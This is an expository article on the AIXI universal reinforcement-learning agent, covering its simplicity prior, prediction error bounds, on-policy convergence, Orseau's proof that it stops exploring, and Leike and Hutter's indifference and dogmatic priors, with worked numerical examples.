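# Simplicity priors in universal reinforcement-learning agents such as AIXI

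## How AIXI combines a simplicity prior with reward maximisation

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent acting in an unknown environment. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It initially gives simpler environments more probability, revises those probabilities as observations arrive, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer, however fast, could do the calculation it requires, so it serves as a yardstick. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

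The model joins two older theories. Decision theory determines what an agent should do once it has a probability for every outcome of every action, but leaves open where the probabilities come from. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to assign them for pure prediction, which is to assume that a computer program produces the data and give shorter programs higher probability. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Marcus Hutter replaced the unknown probabilities of decision theory with a version of Solomonoff's. He called the resulting agent AIξ, with the Greek letter xi, and suggested the spelling AIXI for people without a Greek keyboard. He worked the theory out in full in his 2005 book.

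### The cycle of action and percept

At each time step t, the agent performs an action aₜ and the environment responds with a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data packets it sends over a network, and its observations are the readings of its cameras and other sensors. The reward may come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal.

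A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. An environment, written ν, is a rule that gives the probability of each percept from the history and the latest action. The true environment, written μ, is the one the agent is actually in. Percepts may depend on the agent's past actions but not on its future ones. The agent and environment exchange only actions and percepts, which is accurate for a program that plays chess but less accurate for a robot whose computer is part of the world it moves through.

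Most work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) also assumes that the next percept depends only on the last percept and action. AIXI does not assume this. Its environment may respond to events far in the past, hide most of what happens in it, and contain traps, which are parts the agent cannot leave once it has entered. The agent's situation is therefore its whole history, which never occurs twice. An ordinary learning algorithm can return to the same state many times and average the results, but AIXI must learn by finding rules that connect situations that are all different.

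### What a policy is worth

The agent tries to maximise its total reward, but over an endless future that total may be infinite, in which case it can't be used to rank policies. A discount function solves this by giving each time step t a weight γₜ ≥ 0, with the weights adding up to a finite sum. Γₜ denotes the total weight of step t and all later steps. The usual choice is geometric discounting, where γₜ = γᵗ for some constant γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the remaining weight, so later rewards hardly affect the agent's choices. A discount function can also drop to zero after some step m, which gives the agent a finite lifetime. Hutter's original definition used such a finite horizon and weighted all rewards within it equally.

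The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h that leads up to step t, is the discounted reward it can expect from there on:

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) × expected value of (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …)

The expectation is over all the futures that can arise when π acts in ν. Rewards are assumed to lie between 0 and 1, and dividing by Γₜ keeps the value in the same range. A policy has value 1 if it gets the highest reward at every step and 0 if it never gets any reward. If the sets of possible actions and percepts are also finite, every environment has at least one optimal policy, meaning one whose value no other policy exceeds after any history.

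Chess illustrates why AIXI is defined to maximise reward over the whole future and not just the next reward. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, imagines an environment that consists of one chess game after another, with a reward of 1 for each win and nothing in between. An agent that maximises only its next reward has no reason to prefer one opening move to another. Rewarding it for captured pieces would not help much, since it would capture pieces and lose games.

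An agent that knew μ could, in principle, work out its best action by reasoning backwards. For a finite lifetime, it would consider every history that might lead up to the final step and find the action with the highest expected reward in each. It would then use those answers to do the same for the step before, and so on back to the present, always averaging over percepts and maximising over actions. This method predates AIXI, and it leaves open what the agent should use in place of μ when it does not know μ.

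### A prior over every computable environment

The natural approach is to average over candidate environments, which requires a prior, meaning a starting probability for each environment. Physicists can choose priors by treating symmetrical cases alike or by taking the most spread-out distribution that fits the known constraints. Hutter argued in 2003 that these methods work in statistical physics but that only Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations, is general enough for every situation an agent might meet. To apply the razor, an agent needs a numerical measure of simplicity.

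Kolmogorov complexity supplies the number. A universal Turing machine is a machine that can run any program; a modern programming language with unlimited memory comes to the same thing. Fix one such machine and call it U. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U produce x:

K(x) = the smallest length of any program p with U(p) = x

A string of one million ones has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. Most long strings are patternless in this way.

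The definition depends on U, and a string that takes ten bits to describe in one language may take ten thousand in another. The invariance theorem bounds this difference. Since U can run any program, it can run an interpreter that executes code written for any other universal machine U′. Anything with a short program on U′ therefore has a program on U that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. So changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, which is the same for every object. A perverse enough choice of machine makes the interpreter enormous, and then the theorem still holds, but the bound is too loose to be of much use for any particular object.

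Environments have complexities too. One can list mechanically every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, by printing better and better lower estimates without any guarantee of how far off the latest one is. Such environments are "lower semicomputable", and they include all the computable ones. The complexity K(ν) of an environment is the complexity of its number in the list. Its prior weight is then

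w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits gets 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 30. The machine accepts no program that is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1 and can serve as probabilities. Every environment on the list has a positive weight, however complex it is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use the term universal prior for any weights that are all positive and add up to at most 1, of which 2^(−K) is the standard choice.

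Rewards are part of the percept, so a program for an environment has to generate the rewards as well as the observations. The prior therefore favours environments in which a short program can generate both.

The universal mixture, ξ, is the average of all the environments with these weights. The probability it gives to a series of percepts, when the agent takes a given series of actions, is

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = the sum, over all environments ν, of w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

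The mixture conditions on the agent's actions but does not predict them. The agent's percepts count as evidence about which environment it is in, but its own actions do not.

There is another road to the same mixture, closer to Solomonoff's own. Toss a fair coin again and again and feed the results to U as if they were a program. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of n bits is 2^(−n). Give the machine the agent's actions on a separate tape, let it run, and ask how likely it is to print a given series of percepts. The answer is the sum of 2^(−length) over all the programs that print it:

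ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that turn a₁…aₜ into e₁…eₜ

The preference for simplicity comes from generating programs with random bits and is not added by hand. Random bits produce short programs far more often than long ones, so the shortest program that fits the data contributes most to the sum. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains why feeding random bits to a universal machine amounts to drawing a set of probabilistic laws at random, with shorter laws more likely, and then generating data at random according to those laws. The opening bits specify a particular machine, and the remaining bits are that machine's input.

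Leike and Hutter describe the two definitions as equivalent but not necessarily equal. The weight 2^(−K) reflects only an environment's shortest program, while coin tossing counts all of its programs, which matters when an environment has no very short program but a huge number of medium-length ones. *A Technical Introduction* warns that the weights coin tossing gives to individual environments can differ from 2^(−K) and, unlike K itself, do not stay the same up to a constant when the machine changes. The theory of AIXI mostly uses whichever form suits the proof.

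Some programs print a few percepts and then stop, or run forever without printing another. The probabilities of all the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that no further percept comes. Probability assignments that allow such a shortfall are called semimeasures. The theory has to include them because a machine can list all programs, but no algorithm can filter out those that will eventually stop printing percepts. Leike and Hutter regard the use of semimeasures as chiefly a technical trick, however one interprets the missing probability.

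### How well the mixture predicts

The best reason to trust a prior based on program length is how well it predicts. In a simpler task without actions, a predictor guesses each next bit of a sequence that some program generates, such as the binary digits of π. The predictor knows nothing about the source and always guesses the bit with the higher probability under ξ. If the shortest program for the sequence has K bits, the predictor makes at most K errors over the entire infinite sequence.

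Leike's proof is short. The program for the true sequence contributes 2^(−K) to the mixture, so ξ never gives the sequence a lower probability than that, however long it runs. The predictor always guesses the likelier bit, so when it is wrong, ξ had given the actual bit a probability of at most one half. Each error therefore at least halves the probability of the sequence so far. Since that probability starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 2^(−K), the predictor makes at most K errors. This bound holds whatever the sequence describes, so a program of 1,000 bits leads to at most 1,000 errors whether it generates π or the positions of the planets.

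Environments with chance in them need a different statement, since even a predictor that knows the true probabilities will often guess wrong. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that ξ's probabilities converge to the true ones. If the differences between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to each next bit are squared and added up over an infinite sequence, the expected total is at most about 0.35 × K(μ), so the differences must shrink towards zero. Hutter later compared the errors directly in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. If a predictor that knows μ expects E errors, one that uses ξ expects at most H + √(2EH) more, where H is about 0.69 × K(μ). For example, if K(μ) is 100 bits and the predictor that knows μ expects 10,000 errors, not knowing μ adds at most about 12 per cent. If it expects a million errors, not knowing μ adds at most about 1.2 per cent.

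The bound on errors doesn't show when the last error will occur. Leike notes that although the predictor makes few errors, its remaining doubt about the next bit of a computable sequence shrinks more slowly than any rate a program could compute. A bound on total errors is also of little use to someone who has already watched a sequence for a long time and is interested only in future errors. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* develops bounds for that case, based on how complex the source remains given the data already seen. No predictor can learn every sequence, because for any predictor one can define a sequence that always continues with the bit the predictor considers less likely. For ξ, no program can generate such a sequence, since otherwise the bound of K errors would apply.

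The invariance theorem also applies to these results, because using a different universal machine changes K, and therefore the maximum number of errors, by a constant. A poor machine makes the predictor learn slowly, perhaps extremely slowly, but it still learns eventually. No comparable theorem holds for an agent that chooses actions.

### AIXI as the best policy in the mixture

The definition of AIXI is now short. AIXI is a policy that is optimal in the universal mixture ξ. Where an informed agent would maximise its value in μ, AIXI maximises its value in ξ, given the history so far. In Hutter's form, with a lifetime of m steps and no discounting, the action at step t after history h is

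aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ)

Here "argmax" means the action that makes everything to its right greatest, and each Σ is a sum over all the percepts that might come at that step. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. For each possible future up to the last step, AIXI adds up the rewards and multiplies the total by the probability that ξ gives to that future's percepts. It sums these products over the possible last percepts and keeps the last action with the greatest sum. It repeats this for each earlier step, back to the present, and then performs the action with the greatest sum. AIXI therefore chooses the action that leads to the most reward on average over all the programs that could have produced what it has seen, with longer programs given less weight.

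Each later maximum is inside the sums over earlier percepts, so each later action can depend on the percepts AIXI has received by then. An action that brings no immediate reward but reveals where to find reward can therefore rank above one that gives a small reward now. AIXI has no separate rule for curiosity or experiment, and explores only when doing so maximises its expected total reward.

The same agent has a second description that is often easier to work with. After a history h, Bayes' rule turns the prior weight of each environment into a posterior weight: multiply w(ν) by the probability that ν gave to the percepts in h, then divide by the probability that ξ gave to them. As Leike shows, the value of any policy in the mixture is then a weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

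V(π, ξ, h) = the sum, over all environments ν, of w(ν | h) × V(π, ν, h)

AIXI follows the policy that maximises this average. If two actions tie for the best, AIXI can take either, so one prior may define several AIXIs.

A designer chooses only the sets of actions and percepts, the discount function or horizon, and the universal machine. Hutter wrote in 2000 that the model depends "slightly" on the machine, and called the theory parameterless.

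### A choice among three environments

A toy example shows how the parts work together. Suppose only three environments are possible, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 8 bits. (Real programs would be far longer, and the full prior would spread the rest of its weight over infinitely many other environments.) The agent's lifetime is two steps. In the first, its actions have no effect and it earns no reward, but a light may come on. In the second, it presses a left or a right button and collects its reward.

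| Environment | Prior weight | Chance of light | Weight after light | Share after light | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3 bits) | 32/256 | 1/2 | 16/256 | 64% | 0.5 | 0 |
| B (5 bits) | 8/256 | 1 | 8/256 | 32% | 0 | 0.9 |
| C (8 bits) | 1/256 | 1 | 1/256 | 4% | 0 | 1 |

Before anything happens, A has 32/41 of the weight, or 78 per cent. If the agent had to press a button now, it would press left, which is worth 0.39 on average, compared with 0.20 for right.

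Then the light comes on. A gave that event a probability of one half, so its weight drops from 32 parts to 16. B and C gave it a probability of one, so their weights stay at 8 and 1, for a total of 25 parts. The left button is now worth 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.320 and the right button is worth 0.32 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.328, so the agent presses right.

It does so even though A is still the most probable environment by a factor of two, and in A the right button gives no reward. Environment C makes the difference despite its probability of only 4 per cent. Without it, left would have the higher expected reward, in the ratio 8 to 7.2. An agent that first picked the best explanation and then acted on it would behave differently. One standard way to pick is the principle of minimum description length, which selects the program with the smallest sum of its own length and the number of bits needed to encode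 the data with its help. A scores 3 + 1 = 4, since an event of probability one half takes one bit to encode, while B scores 5 and C scores 8, so the agent picks A and presses left.

AIXI keeps many explanations instead of settling on one in this way, and each affects every decision in proportion to its weight and to how much is at stake in it. If the light had stayed dark, B and C would have been eliminated, because both gave that outcome zero probability. An environment can be eliminated only in this way. One with some randomness in it merely loses weight when something unlikely happens, and may regain it later. In the real model, infinitely many environments survive any finite history, including many that agree about everything so far but disagree about what comes next. Solomonoff's theory already had this feature, which writers on the subject often trace to Epicurus, who advised keeping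 every explanation that fits the facts. Ockham's razor sets the weights of these explanations without eliminating any of them.

The three-way example can be worked out by hand, but the full calculation is impossible, even with more time or memory. To find K(x), one would have to run all the shorter programs and see whether any of them prints x. Some will still be running after a year, and no general method can determine whether such a program will ever print anything. K can therefore only be approximated from above, and ξ from below. Hutter acknowledged from the start that AIXI is uncomputable, and Leike later established how uncomputable it is. He proved that no program can keep revising its guess at AIXI's next action and always settle on the right one eventually, even if nobody has to know when it has settled. One reason is that two actions can have close values, such as 0.320 and 0.328,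 and some values may be so close that no estimate, however refined, can determine which is larger. Such a program does exist if one accepts a policy whose value falls short of the best by some small fixed margin.

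## What AIXI learns about the world and what it never tests

AIXI predicts with the same kind of mixture that makes so few errors on sequences, and it learns to predict what follows from its own behaviour. But it may never learn what would follow from any other behaviour, and its beliefs about that may depend on its prior forever.

### The value of its own policy

In his 2005 book, Hutter proved that when an agent follows a policy π in the true environment μ, the value that the mixture gives to π converges to the real one:

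V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 as the history h grows

This is on-policy convergence, because the history has to come from π itself acting in μ. Hutter showed that the gap vanishes on average over histories, and Leike later showed that it vanishes with probability 1. The theorem holds for every policy, including AIXI's own, so AIXI eventually estimates its future reward accurately.

The proof rests on the same lower bound that limits the mixture's errors on sequences. Whatever the agent does and whatever percepts arrive,

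ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) ≥ w(μ) × μ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

If ξ kept predicting noticeably worse than μ, its probability for the history would shrink relative to μ's until it broke this bound, so its predictions must approach μ's. A 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins extends this from the next percept to the whole future. Eventually ξ and μ give nearly the same probability to every future event under π, however distant. A policy's value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, so if ξ and μ agree on the probability of every event to within 0.001, they also agree on the value to within 0.001.

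The inequality also limits how far the posterior weight of the true environment is likely to fall. If μ is deterministic, it gives probability 1 to whatever happens, so its weight never falls below its prior value. Otherwise, a run of misleading observations can lower the weight, but the probability that it ever drops below a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1 per cent.

Leike proves the same convergence for an agent that predicts with only the explanation selected by minimum description length, so convergence does not require averaging over many explanations. Both agents need to keep receiving percepts that bear on the question, and each receives them only for the policy it follows.

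### Why other actions are different

The lower bound on ξ holds for actions the agent never takes as well, but no percepts ever arrive to put it to work. Take two environments, ν₁ and ν₂, that agree about everything the agent has done so far and disagree about something it has not done. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of their weights after history h is

w(ν₁ | h) / w(ν₂ | h) = [w(ν₁) / w(ν₂)] × [probability ν₁ gave to the percepts in h / probability ν₂ gave to them]

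The two environments assigned those percepts the same probability, so the second factor is 1 and the ratio after a million steps still equals the prior ratio. Leike and Hutter describe the bias of AIXI's prior as "retained indefinitely".

AIXI can still predict the results of actions it has not tried. If nine buttons out of ten have followed one rule, a short program will probably apply the rule to the tenth, and the simplicity prior will favour that program. The prediction may well be right, but if it is wrong and makes the tenth button look unattractive, AIXI has no reason to press it and find out. This is compatible with on-policy convergence, which means only that AIXI's estimate for its own policy approaches the truth, so some other policy could still do far better.

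### Two levers

A small example shows when a Bayesian agent tests a doubtful option. At each step, the agent pulls one of two levers. It knows that the old lever always gives a reward of 0.5. It has never pulled the new lever, which always gives 0.9. The agent assigns probability q to the new lever always giving 0.9 and probability 1 − q to it always giving 0, so a single pull would show which is true.

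With geometric discounting, the current step carries a share 1 − γ of the remaining weight. Staying with the old lever is worth 0.5. Pulling the new lever once, and then keeping whichever is better, is worth

0.9 × q + 0.5 × γ × (1 − q)

If the new lever is good, the agent gains 0.4 at every step from now on. If it is bad, the agent loses 0.5 for a single step. The test is worth making when 0.4 × q is greater than 0.5 × (1 − γ) × (1 − q), or in terms of odds, when

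q / (1 − q) > 1.25 × (1 − γ)

Under a simplicity prior, the odds that the lever is good rather than bad halve with each extra bit needed to describe the environment with the good lever, compared with the one with the bad lever.

| Discount factor γ | Probability q at which testing breaks even | Most extra bits at which the agent still tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.5% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1.23% | 6 |
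| 0.999 | 0.125% | 9 |

A patient agent will therefore test even an option it considers very unlikely to be good. But suppose that γ is 0.99 and the environment with the good lever takes seven more bits to describe, which makes q less than 1 per cent. The agent pulls the old lever and receives 0.5. Both environments gave that reward probability 1, so q stays the same and the agent faces the same choice at the next step. It therefore never pulls the new lever, and it loses 0.4 per step forever even though it predicts every reward it receives correctly.

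Suppose that, in the bad case, pulling the new lever ends all reward permanently, an outcome called hell. Testing is then worth 0.9 × q, and the agent tests only if q exceeds 5/9, whatever the discount factor, so greater patience doesn't make it more willing to test. The dogmatic prior relies on this. It is a universal prior that puts high weight on hell following any departure from a chosen policy.

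### Why the invariance theorem does not cover action

Changing the universal machine multiplies or divides each environment's prior weight by at most a constant factor. A predictor receives the same observations whatever it believes, and with enough of them this factor stops mattering. Suppose a new machine makes the true environment 1,000 times less probable relative to a rival, but each observation is twice as probable under the true environment as under the rival. Ten observations offset the change, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

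The lever-puller has no such assurance. Let γ be 0.99, so that the agent tests the new lever if the odds that it is good are better than 1 to 80. On one machine, the good lever takes three extra bits to describe, so the odds are 1 to 8, and the agent pulls it and collects 0.9 from then on. On another machine, the odds are 1,000 times worse, or 1 to 8,000, and the agent stays with the old lever. A single pull would correct the second agent, but under its prior the odds are too low for it to try. A bounded change in the prior has therefore produced a permanent difference in behaviour. A larger γ only moves the threshold, since for any γ below 1 there is some machine on which the odds fall below the threshold.

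Hutter's early remark that the model depends only "slightly" on the machine therefore holds fairly well for its predictions on policy, but not for its actions. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. They also could not show, without further assumptions about the machine, that AIXI succeeds in any of several narrower classes of problem, such as all bandit problems (choices among levers with unknown payouts, like the one above) or all sequence-prediction tasks.

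### Orseau's proof that AIXI stops exploring

A bad start might matter less if AIXI were sure to correct it eventually. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two criteria for this, both based on the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value any policy could achieve from the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero in every environment in the class, which allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

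Both definitions evaluate the agent only against what is achievable from its current position. An agent that has entered a hell counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out this leniency, but some leniency is unavoidable. Leike gives a pair of environments in which the first action leads either to reward 1 forever or to reward 0 forever, with the two actions swapped between the environments. No agent can know in advance which environment it is in, so no agent could satisfy a criterion that penalized a wrong first action in both.

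Hutter conjectured in his book that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that it is not, and that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over such a broad class can be.

Leike's version of the proof uses on-policy convergence. In the environment μ, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5, and an exploratory action leads down a long corridor with no reward. The corridor is longer the later the agent enters it, so that entering at step t uses up all but a fraction 1/t of the remaining discounted weight. If AIXI kept entering the corridor forever, the true value of its policy at late entries would be close to zero, and by on-policy convergence so would its own estimate. But μ is deterministic, so it keeps at least its prior weight w(μ), and in μ the safe action is worth 0.5. AIXI must therefore value playing safe at w(μ)/2 or more. This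 bound is fixed, so the estimated value of AIXI's policy would eventually fall below it, which is a contradiction because AIXI always picks the policy it values most. AIXI therefore never enters the corridor again after some step t₀.

A second environment can be identical to μ up to t₀ and then give a reward of 1 every time the agent takes the exploratory action. AIXI sees the same history in both environments and behaves the same way. From t₀ on, it receives 0.5 at every step in the second environment when it could receive 1, and this constant gap means it fails the weak criterion as well as the strong one. AIXI is not trapped, because it could double its reward at any step after t₀ by taking the exploratory action.

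Orseau calls this the good enough effect. It is less clear whether it is a fault in AIXI. In the abstract of his later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), he describes the behaviour as "still the most rational one". An example adapted from Leike shows why one might agree. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.995, and exactly one of a thousand others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. With γ = 0.99, an agent that insists on finding the best lever can expect a value of about 0.1, because it will probably spend hundreds of steps earning nothing. The Bayesian agent takes its 0.995 and never learns which lever was best. This is correct by the agent's own beliefs, and most people would call it correct without that qualification. But the same reasoning leaves an agent with a badly chosen prior at the 0.5 lever forever, and the agent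 can't tell from its own experience which situation it is in.

### No deterministic policy does better on the strong criterion

Choosing a different deterministic policy would not fix AIXI's failure to be strongly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or otherwise, meets this criterion in the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable.

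Their proof uses two actions, up and down. In the first environment, up always gives a reward of 0.5 and down always gives 0, so the value of a strongly asymptotically optimal policy must approach 0.5. A stretch of steps counts as long if it covers just over a quarter of the remaining discounted weight, which takes 29 steps when γ = 0.99. At the start of a long stretch of down, the policy's value would be at most 3/8. Therefore, after some step T, the policy never plays another long stretch of down.

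The second environment is the same until T. After that, playing down for one long stretch unlocks a reward of 1, which the agent receives on the last step of the stretch and whenever it plays down afterwards. Always playing down is worth at least 3/4 here. The policy under test has the same experience as in the first environment, so it never unlocks the reward and gets at most 1/2. The gap is therefore at least 1/4 forever. Kim and Lee (2026) restate the result in *A Model-Free Universal AI*: no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee to end up within any margin smaller than 1/4 of the best value in every environment.

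Strong optimality in the first environment requires the policy to give up long experiments, after which it can miss changes in the world. A randomised policy can avoid this problem by keeping the chance of starting a long experiment small but above zero at every step, so that no step T exists. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs an agent with randomised exploration that meets the strong criterion for bounded horizons.

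No computable deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, because for any such policy a program can generate an environment that gives reward 0 whenever the agent follows the policy and 1 whenever it departs from it. AIXI is uncomputable, so this argument does not apply to it, but Orseau's does. Lattimore and Hutter constructed an uncomputable policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments with geometric discounting. Their policy adds bursts of exploration that become longer and rarer over time.

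### The exception for ergodic environments

A Bayesian agent learns to act optimally in ergodic Markov decision processes without any addition to its design. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the past affects the future only through the current state. If the process is also ergodic, the agent can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that if any policies converge to the best value in every environment of a class, the Bayesian agent for that class does too, and that ergodic Markov decision processes are such a class. The result requires a horizon that grows as the agent ages, so that it looks further and further ahead.

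The proof compares the agent with a set of rivals. Rival πₜ forgets everything at step t, explores the whole environment afresh, and then exploits what it has found. For a given level of confidence, the exploration takes a roughly fixed number of steps. If that number is 1,000, it uses up a tenth of a horizon of 10,000 steps but only a thousandth of a horizon of a million. As the horizon grows, the rival's shortfall from the best value goes to zero in every environment in the class. The Bayesian agent maximises the weighted average of values, so its average shortfall is no larger than the rival's:

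w(μ | h) × (agent's shortfall in μ) ≤ the sum, over all ν in the class, of w(ν | h) × (shortfall of πₜ in ν)

The right-hand side goes to zero. The weight of the true environment does not, so the agent's shortfall in μ must.

The two-lever example shows the effect of a growing horizon. Suppose the odds that the new lever is good are 1 to 1,000. With γ fixed at 0.99, the agent never tests it. Now let the discount weight of step t be 1/(t(t+1)). The horizon then grows in proportion to the agent's age, because at any step t, half the remaining weight lies at or beyond step 2t. A wasted pull therefore loses a steadily smaller share of the remaining discounted reward, and the agent pulls the new lever at about step 2,500. With a bounded horizon, the agent may never make such a test, and Leike notes that a dogmatic prior can then keep the Bayesian agent on one policy forever, even when every environment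 in the class is ergodic.

The exception applies only to an agent whose prior contains nothing but ergodic processes. AIXI's prior contains every computable environment, including those in which the new lever leads to hell, so AIXI can still suspect that outcome even if its actual world is ergodic. A growing horizon does not help in this broader class either. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, with the weights 1/(t(t+1)), no deterministic policy, computable or not, is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. An environment can make its best reward available only through an experiment that lasts from step t to step 2t. An agent that runs such experiments forever spends too large a share of its time on them for its average performance to recover, and one that stops will miss the reward if it appears later.

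## Universal priors that freeze the agent's behaviour

In the two-lever example, the agent stayed with the worse lever because its universal machine happened to make the better one look improbable. In a paper for the 2015 Conference on Learning Theory, Leike and Hutter asked how bad this can get if someone chooses the machine deliberately. They built one universal prior under which every action looks equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime, and another under which AIXI follows an arbitrary policy for as long as it expects more than a tiny amount of reward from that policy. Both priors give every environment a positive weight, so an agent with either prior still qualifies as AIXI.

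### The indifference prior

Suppose the agent lives for m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. Take an ordinary universal machine U and build a new machine U′ from it. U′ reads the first m bits of any program as a key, s, and treats the remaining bits, p, as a program for U. Before it passes an action on to p, it looks at the key bit for that step. If the bit is 1, it swaps the action for the other one, and if the bit is 0, it leaves the action alone:

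U′(sp, a₁…aₜ) = U(p, a₁…aₜ xor s₁…sₜ)

Here "xor" stands for the swapping. After step m the key has run out, so actions pass through unchanged. U′ is still universal, because putting a key of m zeros in front of any program makes U′ run that program exactly as U would.

The mixture for U′ comes from feeding it coin tosses. The first m tosses choose the key, so all 2ᵐ keys are equally likely. Let m be 3 and suppose the agent plans the actions 0, 1, 1. The eight possible keys turn this plan into the eight possible strings of three actions, each exactly once. The plan 0, 0, 0 yields the same eight strings in a different order, and so does every other plan. Therefore

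ξ′(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = the average of ξ(e₁…eₘ | b₁…bₘ) over all 2ᵐ action strings b

The agent's actions do not appear on the right-hand side, so they do not affect the percepts it expects. For example, if ξ assigns probability 0.9 to a reward of 1 after the left button and 0.2 after the right button, then ξ′ assigns it 0.55 after either.

The agent cannot learn from experience which action is better, because the key has a separate bit for each step. When the agent presses left and receives a reward, it learns something about the bit for that step, which no longer matters, and nothing about the bit for the next. The one-time pad in cryptography uses the same method, making a message unreadable with a random key of the same length. All actions therefore stay tied after every history, so every policy is optimal in ξ′, including the one that ξ ranks lowest, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely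 on how it breaks ties. With more than two actions, the machine uses the key to rotate through the list of actions instead of swapping a pair, and the argument is the same.

The result holds only for a finite lifetime, because an endless future would need an endless key, which no finite program can contain. With discounting, a finite key nearly achieves the same result. If γ = 0.99, a 459-bit key covers 99 per cent of the total weight, so at the start the values of any two policies differ by at most 0.01.

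Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. It also has to suit the agent's lifetime, because if the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, actions after step m count again and the theorem no longer applies. Leike and Hutter point out that pure prediction has a similar weakness. If the shortest program for a sequence has more than m bits, the bound on a predictor's errors permits an error at each of the first m steps, so an odd enough machine can make a predictor useless for m steps too. In this respect, the indifference prior is an extreme case of the slow start that the error bounds for prediction already allow.

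### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior does its damage without any slow start. It relies on a short lemma about mixing. Take any universal mixture ξ with lower semicomputable weights and any single environment ρ from the list. Give ξ a share q greater than 0 and ρ a share q′, with the two adding up to at most 1. Then

qξ + q′ρ

is again a universal mixture. Every environment keeps q times its old weight, which is still positive, and ρ receives q′ on top. A designer can therefore put 99.9 per cent of the prior on one favourite environment and still have a universal prior. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which studies priors over Turing machines themselves, describes the lemma as closely related to its own main theorem. One consequence it draws is that averaging over all universal machines leads back to the same class of priors.

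Now choose any computable policy π, however silly, and a small number ε. Define a threatening environment τ as follows. While the agent takes the actions that π would take, τ gives every percept the same probability as ξ does. At the first action that π would not take, τ gives reward 0 with a blank observation, and it does so at every step from then on. This is an environment on the list, because a program can compute π and can approximate ξ from below. The new mixture is

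ξ′ = ½τ + (ε/2)ξ

The two shares add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows. Only their ratio, 1 to ε, affects the agent's choices.

Leike and Hutter prove that if the agent has followed π so far and π's value in ξ exceeds ε, then π's next action is the only optimal action in ξ′. The prior is called dogmatic because they compare π to an arbitrary "dogmatic ideology" that AIXI obeys for fear of hell.

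The proof first looks at what the agent can learn about τ. As long as it follows π, both τ and ξ give each percept the same probability, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same number. The posterior share of τ is therefore

½ξ(h) / (½ξ(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

after every such history h, where ξ(h) is the probability that ξ gave to the percepts in h. This is also the share it had at the start.

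Next comes the value of each option. If the agent keeps to π, it expects the same from τ as from ξ, so π is worth exactly what ξ says it is worth. If the agent departs, it gets 0 in τ. In ξ it gets at most 1, and ξ has only a share of ε/(1 + ε). Departing is therefore worth at most

ε/(1 + ε)

which is less than ε. A policy worth more than ε is always better than that.

### The threat at ε = 0.1

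With ε = 0.1, the mixture puts 0.5 on the threat and 0.05 on ξ, so the threat has 10/11 of the total. If the agent follows π and receives a percept to which ξ assigned probability 0.5, the weights fall to 0.25 and 0.025. A percept with probability 0.2 then reduces them to 0.05 and 0.005. The threat's share remains 10/11 for as long as the agent follows π. Deviating from π has a value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so the agent follows any π whose value is above 0.1.

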